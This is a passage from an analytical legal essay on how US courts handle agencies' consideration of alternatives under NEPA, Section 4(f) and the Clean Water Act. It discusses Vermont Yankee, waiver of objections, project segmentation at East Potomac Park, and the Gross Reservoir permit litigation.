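The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that an EIS does not fail because the agency left out some "alternative device and thought conceivable by the mind of man". He judged the Commission by what people knew in 1972, when few officials took conservation seriously. He also required objectors to take part in a way that alerts the agency to their position. They need not prove their case, but under the Commission's test, which he approved, they must show enough "to require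 reasonable minds to inquire further".

The ruling is easy to defend on these facts, because the Commission had repeatedly invited Saginaw to clarify its points. But the Commission's demand that conservation make the whole plant unnecessary is hard to reconcile with *Morton*. A smaller saving might have justified building one reactor instead of two. Rehnquist quoted Leventhal's passage on remote options but did not discuss his view that partial solutions count as alternatives.

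The ruling also left room for the agency's duty to grow. The Commission had said that once conservation methods became practical, its staff and boards would have to examine them whether or not anyone raised them. Rehnquist agreed that the range of alternatives an agency must consider changes as people understand them better. Objectors therefore have to do the most work when an idea is new, because officials have little excuse for missing a familiar one.

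*Vermont Yankee in King Burger's court*, a law review article, argued that the decision weakened the limits earlier cases had placed on agencies. According to *Responding to Alternatives*, in the Michigan Law Review, courts also quote the decision's "mind of man" line outside environmental law, to explain that agencies in general need to answer only "significant and viable" alternatives, or perhaps "reasonably obvious" ones.

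### Mexican trucks and the forfeited objection

In *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court required objectors to be specific. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), it held that objectors who had suggested no alternatives had lost the right to complain about missing ones.

In 1982 Congress stopped Mexican trucking companies from getting new permits to operate in the United States. In 2001, after a trade panel ruled against the United States, the President decided to lift the ban. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety, wrote rules for the companies' applications and inspections. Its environmental assessment (EA) counted the pollution from extra roadside inspections but not from the extra trucks. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the EA because the agency had no power to keep the trucks out.

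The objectors also argued that the agency should have considered alternatives that would reduce the pollution, such as making registration harder or using safety enforcement to get older, dirtier trucks off the road. But none of them had suggested any additional alternative in their comments. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had written the Toledo opinion thirteen years earlier, held that they had forfeited the argument because the agency had never had the chance to examine it.

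This looks somewhat harsh given the dates. The agency published its proposed rules for comment in May 2001. It released the EA and its finding of no significant impact on the same day in January 2002. Anyone who commented on the 2001 proposal could not have known which options the EA would compare. The agency invited more comments in March 2002, but on provisions it had added to the rules. Thomas gave these dates in his account of the case but did not weigh them when he found the forfeiture.

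He allowed an exception. The agency has the main responsibility for complying with NEPA, he wrote, and a flaw might be "so obvious" that nobody needs to point it out, though he did not explain what would count as obvious. He saw no such flaw here, because the objectors had no evidence that their options would make a noticeable difference to air quality, and it was unclear whether the agency had the power to adopt them.

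The opinion is also in some tension with *Morton*. When the objectors said that a full EIS would be useful to people outside the agency, Thomas replied that NEPA is mainly about improving the agency's own decisions. In *Morton*, Leventhal had made the Interior Department discuss import quotas because other people could act on the information. Thomas was writing about environmental effects and did not mention *Morton*, but agencies could use his reasoning to justify leaving out options that only someone else could adopt.

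### Why Hawaii?

The Ninth Circuit's *'Ilio'ulaokalani Coalition v. Rumsfeld* (2006) shows how the exception can work. The US Army planned to convert its brigades over thirty years and studied the plan in two stages, first with one EIS for the whole programme and then with others for particular places. It wanted to convert the 2nd Brigade, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, into a unit built around the Stryker, an eight-wheeled, 20-ton armoured vehicle.

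The Army announced the programme-wide study in the Federal Register and in USA TODAY, but not in Hawaiian newspapers. It did not ask state or local agencies for their views. When the draft came out in 2001, one member of the public nationwide commented on it. The study compared the full plan with no action. In it, the Army named the 2nd Brigade as one of the first to change and wrote that it expected to convert units where they already were, but it did not compare Hawaii with anywhere else.

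In April 2002 the Army began the study for Hawaii, and this time it advertised in local newspapers and held public meetings. It received written comments from 199 people and organisations. When people asked why it was not considering places outside Hawaii, the Army answered that it had settled the location in the earlier study.

Three Hawaiian groups sued. The trial judge relied on *Public Citizen* and held that they had lost their chance to object by not commenting on the first study. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher concluded that nobody had to point out the gap to the Army because it had known all along. Its own reviewers had called the alternatives "meaningless" in 2001. In June 2002 its lawyers admitted at an internal meeting that the choice of sites was not based on any analysis, and predicted that the bases "will probably have to drive on".

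She then rejected the Army's reasons for staying in Hawaii. The Army said that Oahu had the only mountainous jungle among its training grounds, but its study showed that Strykers could not manoeuvre there. The Army was already converting brigades at Fort Lewis in Washington State, and had moved a regiment there from Louisiana. Fletcher objected that the Army argued it had been too early to compare sites in the first study, yet used that study to avoid comparing them in the second. The court ordered a further study that included places outside Hawaii. Earthjustice's *Court of Appeals Orders Army To Stop Stryker Conversion In Hawai'i*, a notice from the law firm that represented the groups, reported that the judges then temporarily halted the conversion.

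Judge Carlos Bea dissented. He thought a national notice was enough for a national programme, and that anyone who asked for the draft would have seen Hawaii in it. He also argued that if the Army had to consider moving one brigade, it would have to consider moving them all. Sending seventy brigades one after another to the least sensitive base, at two and a half years each, would take 175 years. That delay explains why the Army might reject relocation as a general policy, but it is a less convincing reason not to consider it for one brigade that was due to change much sooner than most.

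Thomas's phrase "so obvious" most naturally describes a flaw that any reader of the study would notice, but Fletcher asked what the agency's own staff knew. Her approach makes sense if the purpose of a comment is to tell officials something new, but outsiders may not see the internal messages until they have already sued. It also means that staff who write down their doubts help future opponents, as Judge Wilkinson worried in the Navy case. The Hawaii study would probably have failed under the stricter reading too, since a reader could see that it didn't compare the chosen site with any other.

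### Who can search at the lowest cost

Officials can usually search for alternatives more easily than outsiders, because they have the surveys and engineering reports and can ask an applicant for more information. But officials who have settled on a plan have little reason to look for another. Objectors do have a reason, but they often have to pay for their own experts and can see only what the agency publishes.

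Naming an option can take less expertise than testing it. Someone who lives near Marion, Illinois, might well think of connecting the city to the Rend Lake pipeline, but it takes an engineer to estimate what the connection would cost. It is therefore sensible for outsiders to name the option and give a reason to take it seriously, and for the agency to test it. *Vermont Yankee* comes close to this arrangement if agencies and judges treat its threshold as a modest one. If they demand a worked-out proposal, they shift the work of testing to the people with the least data.

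This division of responsibility does not work for options that only insiders know about. Outsiders can't suggest a site that appears only in an internal file, or a change to the agency's operations that only its staff would think of. The agency has to find these itself, however few comments it receives.

When the agency first announces a study, it can add an option easily, but outsiders have no list to react to. Once it publishes a draft, they can see what is missing, but the agency may have spent years on the options it kept. The comments on the Carmel River dam came at that stage and changed little. The Army asked people in Hawaii for their views after it had chosen the site.

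### Should objectors lose what they did not raise?

Under the waiver rule, objectors lose a point they did not raise in time. The argument for the rule starts with the fact that an agency can answer only the objections it hears. If someone suggests a pipeline during the comment period, engineers can check it in weeks and perhaps adopt it. If someone first suggests it in court, the judge has no expert answer to review and may have to send the whole study back. Bea also stressed that an agency should have the chance to correct its own mistakes before anyone sues.

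Waiver also stops objectors from holding points back. An objector who wants an alternative has good reason to raise it early, because the agency might adopt it, and a later lawsuit would be stronger if the agency ignored it. Without waiver, someone who mainly wants to delay the project may do better by staying quiet until the permit comes out and then asking a court for a new study. Rehnquist warned against this kind of tactic as "unjustified obstructionism".

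But waiver also shuts out people who stayed quiet for innocent reasons, such as never having heard of the study. It can do harm even in cases that never reach court. If no commenter thinks of the better site, the official who signs the decision never sees it, and the public bears the loss. Waiver then makes the agency safer from a lawsuit without improving its study. In 1971 the court in *Calvert Cliffs* had criticised the idea of an agency waiting passively for others to raise issues. Waiver can also encourage objectors to raise everything they can think of, as Saginaw did with its 119 points, and staff or software must then sort the serious suggestions from the rest.

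The Ninth Circuit has taken a middle position. It has refused to make participation a general condition for suing, but it is stricter with people who fail to raise a specific factual point than with those who say the agency broke a procedural rule. In the Hawaii case, the Army's own knowledge was enough to let the groups sue, so the court did not decide whether the Army's notice had been adequate.

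Under other laws, missing a formal step can hurt a challenge even more. On 7 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026) ruled against two environmental groups that opposed a Colorado coal mine expansion. *10th Circ. Says Enviro Groups Skipped Steps In Mine Dispute* (Briseño, 2026) reported that the unanimous panel denied the groups judicial review partly because they had not submitted a formal objection during the permit review. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Coal Mine Expansion Permits Upheld by Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the claims arose under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act, and that the judges held that the Interior Department had some discretion over whether to investigate. The ruling therefore does not change what objectors must do under NEPA. But a group that fights a mine under both laws has to follow two sets of steps, and a good comment on an EIS may not count as a formal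 objection to the permit.

### Comment periods without the CEQ rules

Waiver is easiest to justify when objectors have seen the agency's list of options and had time to respond. The CEQ rules guaranteed that by requiring agencies to take comments on a draft EIS. NEPA itself requires an agency to invite public comments only when it announces the study. Since CEQ rescinded its rules, each agency's own procedures have mostly determined whether the public gets a draft to comment on.

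The Interior Department approved an expansion of about 50 million tons at the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana without a draft EIS, citing an "energy emergency", according to *Interior Approves Expansion for Lawless Montana Coal Mine Without Public Review*, a statement by Earthjustice, which opposes the project. Conservation groups sued over the missing draft, as Farah (2026) reported in *Green groups sue Interior over Montana coal mine expansion*.

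Without a draft, outsiders have to name their alternatives before they know which ones the agency will drop or why. Careful objectors will probably submit long lists, which will give agencies more to read and less reason to take any one suggestion seriously. Objectors would also have a strong answer to a claim of waiver, since they could hardly have criticized a comparison they had not seen. An agency that wants to be able to argue waiver therefore has a reason to keep publishing drafts, even where its own procedures make drafts optional.

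## A Washington golf course and projects split into parts

Outsiders can point out a missing alternative only if the agency publishes a study with a list of options. An agency can avoid publishing one by dividing a project into pieces, each small enough for a light review, a practice lawyers call segmentation. In October 2026 a federal judge halted tree cutting at a public golf course in Washington, D.C., because she thought the government had probably split its project this way.

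### Soil in 2025 and trees in 2026

East Potomac Park is a man-made peninsula near the centre of Washington. It has three golf courses of varying difficulty, and people also run, cycle and picnic around them. A round costs between $17 and $48, according to NPR's *How the East Potomac golf course became a D.C. landmark* (2026). President Trump wants to replace the three courses with one championship course covering almost the whole peninsula, which would remove the perimeter road and the picnic areas.

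The National Park Service, the Interior Department agency that manages the park, already had another plan. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, describes Park Service studies from 2017 and 2019 that recommended restoring the site while keeping the three courses and the historic trees. The 2020 lease to the National Links Trust, the nonprofit that ran the courses, included those recommendations, but little progress followed for years.

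In October 2025 the government dumped more than 30,000 cubic yards of soil on the site, enough to cover an American football field to a depth of about 14 feet. The soil came from the demolition of the White House's East Wing. The government treated the dumping as a categorical exclusion, so it did not have to consider alternatives. Two months later it moved to end the Trust's lease.

The D.C. Preservation League and two golfers sued on 13 February 2026. They brought claims under NEPA, the National Historic Preservation Act and the law that governs the Park Service (Coombe 2026, *League v. Department of Interior*).

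For the next eight months the government described the project differently in public and in court. Trump promised a "U.S. Open-caliber course" in January, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum presented a design by the golf architect Tom Fazio in May, and Trump said in June that construction would start on 1 September. Meanwhile, according to *How Judge Reyes Became the Lorax* (Roberts 2026), government lawyers told Judge Ana Reyes that the redesign was only "conceptual" and that a full NEPA review would come first. They also agreed to warn the plaintiffs before removing more than ten trees. Reyes relied on these assurances and repeatedly declined to step in.

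On Friday 9 October the government approved a tree management plan under a second categorical exclusion. It notified the plaintiffs at the close of business before a holiday weekend, and crews began cutting less than 18 hours later. Lowenstein Sandler counts nearly 430 trees, while Roberts counts nearly 530. The law firm says the government also removed 200 trees that the plan had not specifically identified.

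Reyes ordered a temporary halt on 12 October. A week later Trump announced that work on the redesign would begin immediately, while his lawyers said that no final plan existed and that the tree cutting was routine maintenance. On 26 October, after four officials testified, Reyes issued a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. According to NPR's *A judge halted D.C. golf course renovations* (2026), the injunction bars the government from cutting or seriously damaging any tree in the park without a court order. The government must also give ten business days' written notice before it closes any part of the park or changes it irreversibly.

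### The argument from Seven County

The government argued that Reyes had to accept its decision to treat the pieces of work separately and use an exclusion for each. It relied on *Seven County*, the 2025 ruling in which the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies in NEPA cases.

Reyes answered that judges must defer to an agency's division of a project only if the agency "drew a reasonable and manageable line" between the parts. The Supreme Court had been thinking mainly of projects that are separate in time or place, or outside the agency's control. At East Potomac, two agencies controlled every part of the work, which was all on one site and within a short period.

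She also held that this deference probably does not cover the use of categorical exclusions. She reasoned that *Seven County* requires judges to defer to an agency's detailed analysis, but an exclusion indicates that the agency has done no such analysis.

The government had argued that it was too early to sue because the design was unfinished and a full review would follow. Reyes found that the soil, the end of the lease, the tree cutting and the announced closure already had irreversible consequences. She rejected the "routine maintenance" explanation as a pretext. She also concluded that CEQ's repeal of its NEPA rules, which became final in January 2026, did not end judges' power to review segmentation.

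The government argued that the redesign was too vague to study and that the work already under way was too minor to need study. Under those two positions, it would never have had to compare the options. By the time there was a final design, much of the choice would have been gone. The Army's two studies in Hawaii had also failed to compare the options.

However, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal development on the Great Plains, the Supreme Court held that NEPA requires an EIS for an actual proposal, not for a plan officials are merely contemplating. The government's argument about timing would therefore have been much stronger if it had left the site alone while Fazio worked on his drawings.

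The ruling on exclusions is the part an appeals court is most likely to question. O'Connor and colleagues report that the Eighth Circuit reasoned the opposite way about EAs, finding that deference has "even greater force" for them than for full statements because the law demands less analysis in them. By that logic, an agency might deserve the most deference when it does the least analysis. Reyes's view seems better to me when an agency has written nothing a judge could check, but the agency does make a factual judgement when it decides that a job is minor.

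### Appeals and later orders

The Justice Department appealed to the D.C. Circuit on 27 October, according to Raw Story's *DOJ races to appeals court as Trump's golf course overhaul in jeopardy* (2026). Reyes refused to suspend her injunction during the appeal. Berg (2026), in *Trump Admin. Still Can't Cut Trees At DC Golf Course*, reported on 10 November that Reyes had again rejected the government's attempt to separate the tree removal from the redesign.

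The government then planned to close the park on 15 November for 15 months. At a hearing on 13 November, Reyes asked why the Park Service chose a complete redesign over repairs. NPR reported that officials pointed to Trump's social media posts. They also said the park had to close because its seawall needed repair and the golf course had no operator. They admitted they had no plan yet for the seawall, and Reyes called the lack of an operator "entirely self-inflicted". On 14 November she issued a temporary order to keep the park open.

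Her order kept the course open to the public but did not require the government to run it. The Trust's lease ended on 15 November, and KIOS's *East Potomac's future is unclear* (2026) described golfers marking the holes with twigs and beer cans. The plaintiffs have asked Reyes to order the government to resume operations. *Trump Attacks Biden-Appointed Judge After Block Extended on DC Golf Course* (Castro, 2026) reported that she had extended the order until at least 12 December and set a hearing for 8 December, with the appeal still pending.

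The Commission of Fine Arts also reviewed the design in November, but took no formal action and asked for alternatives to closing the park. On 3 December the National Capital Planning Commission gave the plan preliminary approval, although none of the several dozen witnesses in the first seven hours supported it. Several asked for repairs instead, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump's East Potomac Park golf course plan approved despite overwhelming public opposition*.

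### How the first piece removes options

Splitting a project can hide its total harm. If an agency divides a large project into four parts and finds that each falls just short of a significant effect, it never has to write an EIS, even if the four parts together would plainly need one.

Splitting a project can also make the alternatives worse before anyone compares them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restored East Potomac would be worth $10 million to the public, with the mature trees accounting for $3 million of that, and that a new championship course without those trees would be worth $9 million. An official who compared the two at the start would choose restoration. If an earlier part of the project removes the trees, restoration is worth only $7 million while the new course is still worth $9 million, so the official now has good reason to choose the new course.

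Even an honest study written at that point would reach the wrong answer for the project as a whole. Its no-action option would be a golf course that had already lost its trees, so the loss would no longer count against the redesign. The earlier review covered only the trees, so neither review would have compared $10 million with $9 million.

The logging road cited in the Makah ruling made the timber sale look cheaper, and cutting trees at East Potomac lowers the value of the option officials did not want. In both cases, the early work changes the comparison between the options, whether or not anyone intended it.

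A court's power to stop work matters in a segmentation case because a corrected study can't bring back mature trees that have been cut down. If the reported ban on injunctions in the December 2026 permitting law covers a case like this one, a judge could find that an agency had split its project unlawfully and still have to let the agency finish the pieces.

### Three tests for a fair split

Courts developed much of their approach in highway cases, because states build long roads in sections. The Federal Highway Administration's rules set out three conditions. A section must run between logical end points and be long enough for a broad look at its effects. It must have independent utility, meaning it would be usable and worth its cost even if nobody built the rest. It must not restrict the alternatives for other improvements that are likely to follow.

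The San Antonio expressway shows why the last condition matters. Texas wanted to run the road through a large area of city parkland. The federal transport secretary approved the two end sections, which led up to the park from either side, and left the middle for further study. In *Named Individual Members of the San Antonio Conservation Society v. Texas Highway Department* (1971), the Fifth Circuit rejected the arrangement. Once the end sections were built, a road around the park would have meant abandoning much of them. After Congress released the project from the federal programme, Texas built the road through the parkland without federal money.

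The D.C. Circuit applied similar tests to a gas pipeline in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company proposed four upgrades to the same stretch of line through Pennsylvania and New Jersey. FERC reviewed them separately and wrote only an EA for the one in dispute. The court found that the upgrades were physically and financially connected and that the company had carried them out at around the same time. Gas that entered at one end passed through all the new sections. The court sent the case back to FERC to consider the upgrades together.

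In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), by contrast, the D.C. Circuit allowed a project to be split. Los Angeles had planned a subway of about 18 miles, but federal money was short, so the federal transit agency backed a first section of about four miles. Opponents called this unlawful segmentation. The court disagreed because passengers could use the short line even if the city never extended it, and building it did not settle the route of the rest.

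Independent utility is the easiest of the three conditions for an agency to claim it has met, because almost any work has some use of its own. Soil can raise low ground, and a crew can always find some unhealthy trees. A better test is whether the agency would have done the same work, at the same scale, without the larger project. At East Potomac, the Park Service's own studies had recommended keeping the historic trees, so it is hard to see why maintenance alone would have required cutting hundreds of them in a weekend.

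### Rulings that accepted the agency's line

Since *Seven County*, agencies have usually won arguments about scope. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale, found a strong and consistent trend of deference to agencies, with a handful of cases showing its limits.

In *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC* (2025), the Fifth Circuit considered a pipeline expansion. FERC had already approved replacement compressors, the machines that push gas along the line, and left them out of the expansion's environmental review. O'Connor and colleagues report that the court accepted that the replacements were a separate project and that FERC had drawn a "manageable line" between the two. In *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. United States Forest Service* (2026), the Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning to hold that the Forest Service did not have to evaluate a separate housing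 development along with a mine.

Both results can be reconciled with the older tests. A pipeline company may well need to replace its compressors whether or not it expands, and a housing development does not obviously make it harder to choose a different mine plan. Of the two, the Fifth Circuit's case is closer to *Delaware Riverkeeper* because the compressors and the expansion belonged to the same pipeline, and a judge who looked mainly at that physical connection might have decided it differently.

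The two rulings also addressed a narrower question than the one at East Potomac, namely whether an agency must include another project's effects in its study. At East Potomac, Reyes had to decide whether the government could carry out parts of its own plan before any study compared that plan with other options. An appeals court could accept the deference in both earlier cases and still uphold her injunction.

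### When splitting is reasonable

Large projects often have to be built in stages, because funding arrives a few years at a time or because engineers need to learn from the first section. If Los Angeles had waited for funds for the whole subway, it might have built nothing. An agency can also sensibly write one broad study of a programme and then a shorter one for each site, as long as the broad study compares the options that the later ones treat as settled.

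Urgent repairs are another good reason to split a project. If every repair at East Potomac had to wait for a decision on the redesign, the park would get worse in the meantime. Reyes's November order, quoted in KUNC's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump from moving ahead on Washington public golf course* (2026), left the government free to repair any part of the park or course, as long as it gave the notice her injunction required.

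The government could separate the seawall repair from the rest of the work. Even opponents of the redesign agree that the wall needs fixing, and the repair would be useful whether the park has three courses or one. Yet the government cited the wall as a reason to close the whole park, while it treated work on the soil and trees as unrelated to the redesign. Combining a popular repair with a disputed project can distort a comparison of alternatives as much as splitting a project can, because anyone who rejects the project then appears to reject the repair.

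## Overton Park and Gross Reservoir, where the law restricts the choice itself

An agency that reviews its project as a whole and compares every option fairly can still choose a more harmful one under NEPA. Other federal laws restrict that choice in certain places. Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966 protects public parks, wildlife refuges and historic sites from roads, airports and other transport projects. Rules under the Clean Water Act protect streams and wetlands from being filled in. Both can force officials to reject a project because a better option exists, which gives its backers a strong reason to argue that the other options don't count.

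### A motorway through a Memphis park

Overton Park covers 342 acres near the centre of Memphis, Tennessee, and includes a zoo, a golf course and about 170 acres of forest. Highway planners wanted to run a six-lane section of Interstate 40 through it. The road would have taken 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park.

Under Section 4(f), the transport secretary may approve a project that uses parkland only if there is no "feasible and prudent alternative" to using it and the plan does everything possible to limit the harm. Secretary John Volpe gave the Memphis road final approval in November 1969 without explaining why. A residents' group sued, arguing that the road could go north or south of the park, or in a tunnel under it.

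In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the residents. The government had argued that the word "prudent" let the secretary weigh the park against the cost of other routes, the directness of the road and the disruption to neighbourhoods. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that these considerations would nearly always favour a road through a park, because the public already owns the land and nobody has to leave a home or business there. He reasoned that if Congress had meant officials to give these considerations the same weight as the park, it would not have needed to pass the law.

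Under Marshall's reading, an alternative route is infeasible only if building it would be unsound engineering. It is imprudent only if it presents "unique problems", or if the cost or disruption would reach "extraordinary magnitudes". Section 4(f) therefore limits the reasons an official may use to reject an alternative, and NEPA does not. In the dispute over the Upper West Side tower, HUD could turn down a site it considered better because moving there would delay the project by two years. Under Section 4(f), an ordinary delay like that would probably not have justified a road through a park.

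The Supreme Court told the trial court to review the decision again, using the material Volpe had in front of him instead of statements that officials had written for the lawsuit. The trial court sent the matter back to Volpe, who announced in January 1973 that he could not approve the road because he could not find that there was no feasible and prudent alternative. Tennessee gave up on the route through the park in 1981, after demolishing hundreds of homes along the approaches. Interstate 40 now uses the northern part of the city's ring road.

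### The exception for minor uses

Marshall's test makes little sense for small projects. A city that widens a junction and takes a strip of grass from the edge of a park should not have to ask whether every other design would cause extraordinary problems. In 2005 Congress created an exception for uses with only a "de minimis" impact, meaning one too small to matter. For a park, the transport department does not have to look for ways to avoid the land if it finds that the project will not harm the activities and features that the law protects, gives the public a chance to comment, and gets written agreement from the officials in charge of the park.

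The park officials' written agreement is an effective check if they mainly care about the park, but a weaker one if the same city runs the park and wants the road. In Memphis, local officials had backed the route, and the federal secretary announced in 1968 that he agreed with them. Even so, the exception could not have covered that road, because a highway between the zoo and the forest would clearly have harmed what people go to the park for.

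The 2005 law also required the transport department to clarify the test for larger uses. Under the department's 2008 rules, an alternative can still be rejected as not prudent because of extraordinary cost, or because of the combined effect of several smaller problems. It is also not prudent if it would compromise the project so much that going ahead would be unreasonable given the stated purpose and need. How an agency states a project's purpose, which decided the Toledo airport case, can therefore help rule out routes that would avoid a park.

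### The least damaging practicable alternative

Anyone who wants to put rock, soil or concrete into a stream or wetland needs a permit under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. The Army Corps of Engineers issues the permits and must follow EPA guidelines. The most important guideline, 40 CFR 230.10(a), forbids a permit if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem, unless that alternative would cause other significant environmental damage. The Corps may therefore permit only the least environmentally damaging practicable alternative, or LEDPA.

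To apply the rule, the Corps begins with the project's purpose. An alternative is practicable if it is "available and capable of being done", given cost, existing technology and logistics in light of the overall project purposes. Land the applicant doesn't own can count as an alternative if the applicant could reasonably obtain it.

The guideline also contains two presumptions against the applicant. If a project such as a shopping centre would fill a wetland but does not need to be in or near water, the Corps must presume that practicable alternatives exist elsewhere. It must also presume that practicable alternatives outside wetlands do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem. Both presumptions hold unless the applicant clearly demonstrates otherwise.

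Let *P* be the project's purpose, *A*(*P*) the set of practicable options that meet it, and *h*(*x*) the damage option *x* does to streams and wetlands. The Corps may permit a proposal *p* only if no option *x* in *A*(*P*) has *h*(*x*) < *h*(*p*), leaving aside options that cause other serious damage. As in the Toledo case, adding a clause to *P* can remove options from *A*(*P*) but never add any, so it can make this condition easier to meet. Narrowing the purpose lets an applicant avoid an embarrassing comparison under NEPA, but under the wetlands rule it can turn a project the Corps must refuse into one it may permit.

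### How 303 options became five

Denver Water, a public utility, supplies about 1.5 million people through two unconnected systems. The North System serves 10 percent of its customers and the South System serves 90 percent. In 2002 consultants predicted that demand would exceed supply by 2016. Denver Water also worried that a fire, drought or breakdown in the south would leave most of its customers short of water, and that its northern treatment plant, Moffat, could run out of water in a severe drought.

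The utility proposed to solve both problems by enlarging Gross Reservoir, which feeds the North System. It would raise the dam and fill the extra space with water from Colorado River tributaries on the other side of the Rocky Mountains. The dam's new foundation would sit in a creek, so in 2003 the utility applied to the Corps for a wetlands permit.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Petition for Review of Agency Action* (2024), the Corps defined the purpose as developing 18,000 acre-feet a year of new "firm yield" (water the utility could rely on in a drought) and delivering it to the Moffat plant and some customers upstream of the plant. The EPA had told the Corps in 2003 that a project need not solve the shortage and the imbalance together, and had warned that insisting on both would lead the Corps to overlook ways of solving them separately.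 Colorado Trout Unlimited, a conservation group, suggested joining the two systems with a pipeline called Conduit X.

The Corps kept the combined purpose and used it to screen a long list.

| Step | Options left |
|---|---|
| Initial list | 303 |
| Drop those that fail the purpose or have another "fatal flaw" | 42 |
| Combine water sources, storage and pipes into complete schemes | 34 |
| Drop the most expensive schemes | 14 |
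| Compare environmental damage | 5 |

The Corps compared environmental damage only at the last step, after it had removed most of the options for other reasons. All five remaining options enlarged Gross Dam. One relied on the dam alone, and the others combined a smaller enlargement with other storage or with water rights bought from farmers. Comparing damage last is lawful, since the rule does not count options that cannot work. But a mistake about purpose or cost can eliminate the least damaging option before anyone measures its damage.

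The purpose criteria included the 2016 deadline. The EPA objected that an applicant's preferred timetable is generally not a proper reason to exclude an alternative. The Corps did not issue the permit until 2017, and the utility still had not filled the enlarged reservoir in September 2026. A slower option might well have been ready by then.

### A ruling against a dam already under construction

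Six environmental groups sued in December 2018. The trial judge, Christine Arguello, dismissed the case in 2021 because of confusion over a separate federal licence for the dam, and the appeals court revived it in September 2022. Denver Water began construction that year and says the groups never asked for an order to stop the work while the case was pending.

On 16 October 2024 Arguello ruled that the permit violated both the Clean Water Act and NEPA. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order on Remedies*, issued on 3 April 2025, cancelled the permit and the environmental study behind it. By then the new dam was 60 percent complete. The order halted construction until experts could testify about what was necessary for safety, and permanently barred the utility from enlarging the reservoir, cutting the trees around it or diverting more water into it.

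According to a 29 May order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025), Arguello suspended the halt on construction for 14 days, three days after her ruling, so that Denver Water could go to the appeals court. The utility appealed the next day. She later let it finish the dam for safety reasons but not fill the reservoir's new space. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit weighs Gross Reservoir expansion, judge’s ‘punishment’ of Denver Water* (2026) reported that Denver Water's lawyer told the appeals judges in July 2026 that "alternatives cannot realistically be considered at this point". Two of the judges asked whether Arguello had punished the utility for relying on a permit that was valid when it started building.

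On 15 September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed her, lifted the ban on filling the reservoir and ordered judgment against the groups. According to *Save the Colorado v. Graham* (2026), Denver Water had by then raised the dam by 131 feet at a cost of about $600 million, though the groups' lawyer put the figure above $800 million.

The appeals court did not accept that the finished dam made the lawsuit pointless, since a new study could still reduce some of the harm the groups claimed. It ruled against them because it thought the Corps had acted lawfully. That ruling was the last document listed in the Climate Litigation Database's *Save the Colorado v. Graham* as of 24 November 2026. The parties normally had 45 days to ask for a rehearing, so a request would probably have appeared by then. But the database leaves out some filings, including the opening briefs,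 so the lack of a listed request is only weak evidence that nobody made one.

### Two problems or one

Much of the dispute between the two courts was about the combined purpose. The Corps had used two statements of purpose. The "basic" purpose was to supply more water, which does not require a wetland, so the presumption against the applicant applied. The Corps then used a narrower "overall" purpose, which included delivery to the Moffat plant, to decide which alternatives were practicable. This made the presumption easy to overcome, because any alternative that could not serve Moffat was impracticable by definition.

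Arguello held that the two phrases mean the same thing, as the EPA, which wrote the guidelines, had said for decades. The Corps relied on its own 2009 operating procedures, which it had adopted without public comment. Once she removed the Moffat requirement, nineteen rejected options became eligible again, including sixteen storage sites that would not disturb wetlands. The Corps had recorded little about them because it had dropped them early. She therefore presumed that all of them were practicable, as the guidelines required the Corps to do.

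Arguello's reading of the wording is open to question. The definition of a practicable alternative uses the words "overall project purposes", and drafters who use different phrases usually mean different things. She considered this argument and decided that the EPA had drafted the rule carelessly. Several other courts had accepted the Corps's distinction, though she thought nobody had properly argued the point before them. Her broad purpose also has a practical drawback, because if the goal is just more water, a reservoir that can't reach the northern customers counts as an alternative even when the northern plant is the one at risk.

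On NEPA, she accepted that the record arguably supported both needs, but she could not find a reason why one project had to meet both. Denver Water had once built a link to pump treated water from the south to the north, yet the Corps had not studied that kind of solution in detail.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held that the Corps may include several related purposes when it defines a project's purpose. Arguello wanted the Corps to explain why the two needs had to go together. The appeals court's test is much easier to meet, because most of an applicant's aims for one project will be related in some way.

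In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, the Seventh Circuit refused to assume that two water users with the same shortage needed the same reservoir. Denver, by contrast, had one utility with two problems. A joint solution is more natural there, because the same engineers run both systems and every gallon added in the north also reduces dependence on the south. Two separate projects could also do more total damage than one, but the Corps could have checked this. It was already combining sources, storage and pipes into schemes, so it could have paired a link between the systems with a water source that did not touch a wetland, and compared that pair with the dam.

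### The cost of the alternatives

Cost can make an alternative impracticable, so how an agency estimates cost can determine which alternatives it rejects. The Corps estimated the main construction costs of each of the 34 schemes and added 50 percent to cover everything else, such as permits, measures to offset environmental damage and inflation. It then converted the totals to a relative cost index and rejected the twenty schemes that scored above 5.0.

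Arguello objected that nobody had explained why 50 percent was a reasonable figure. If the index compared each scheme with the cheapest one, the extra 50 percent would also have had no effect on which schemes survived, because multiplying every cost by 1.5 leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

Suppose, with invented figures, that enlarging a dam costs $100 million to build and another $60 million for permits and environmental repairs. A scheme on dry land costs $520 million to build but only $30 million for permits and repairs. If the Corps adds a flat 50 percent to each construction cost, the estimates are $150 million and $780 million, a ratio of 5.2, and it rejects the dry scheme. With the true figures, the totals are $160 million and $550 million, a ratio of about 3.4, and the dry scheme stays under consideration. A flat percentage is biased against the options that do the least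 damage, since they should need less spending on repairs.

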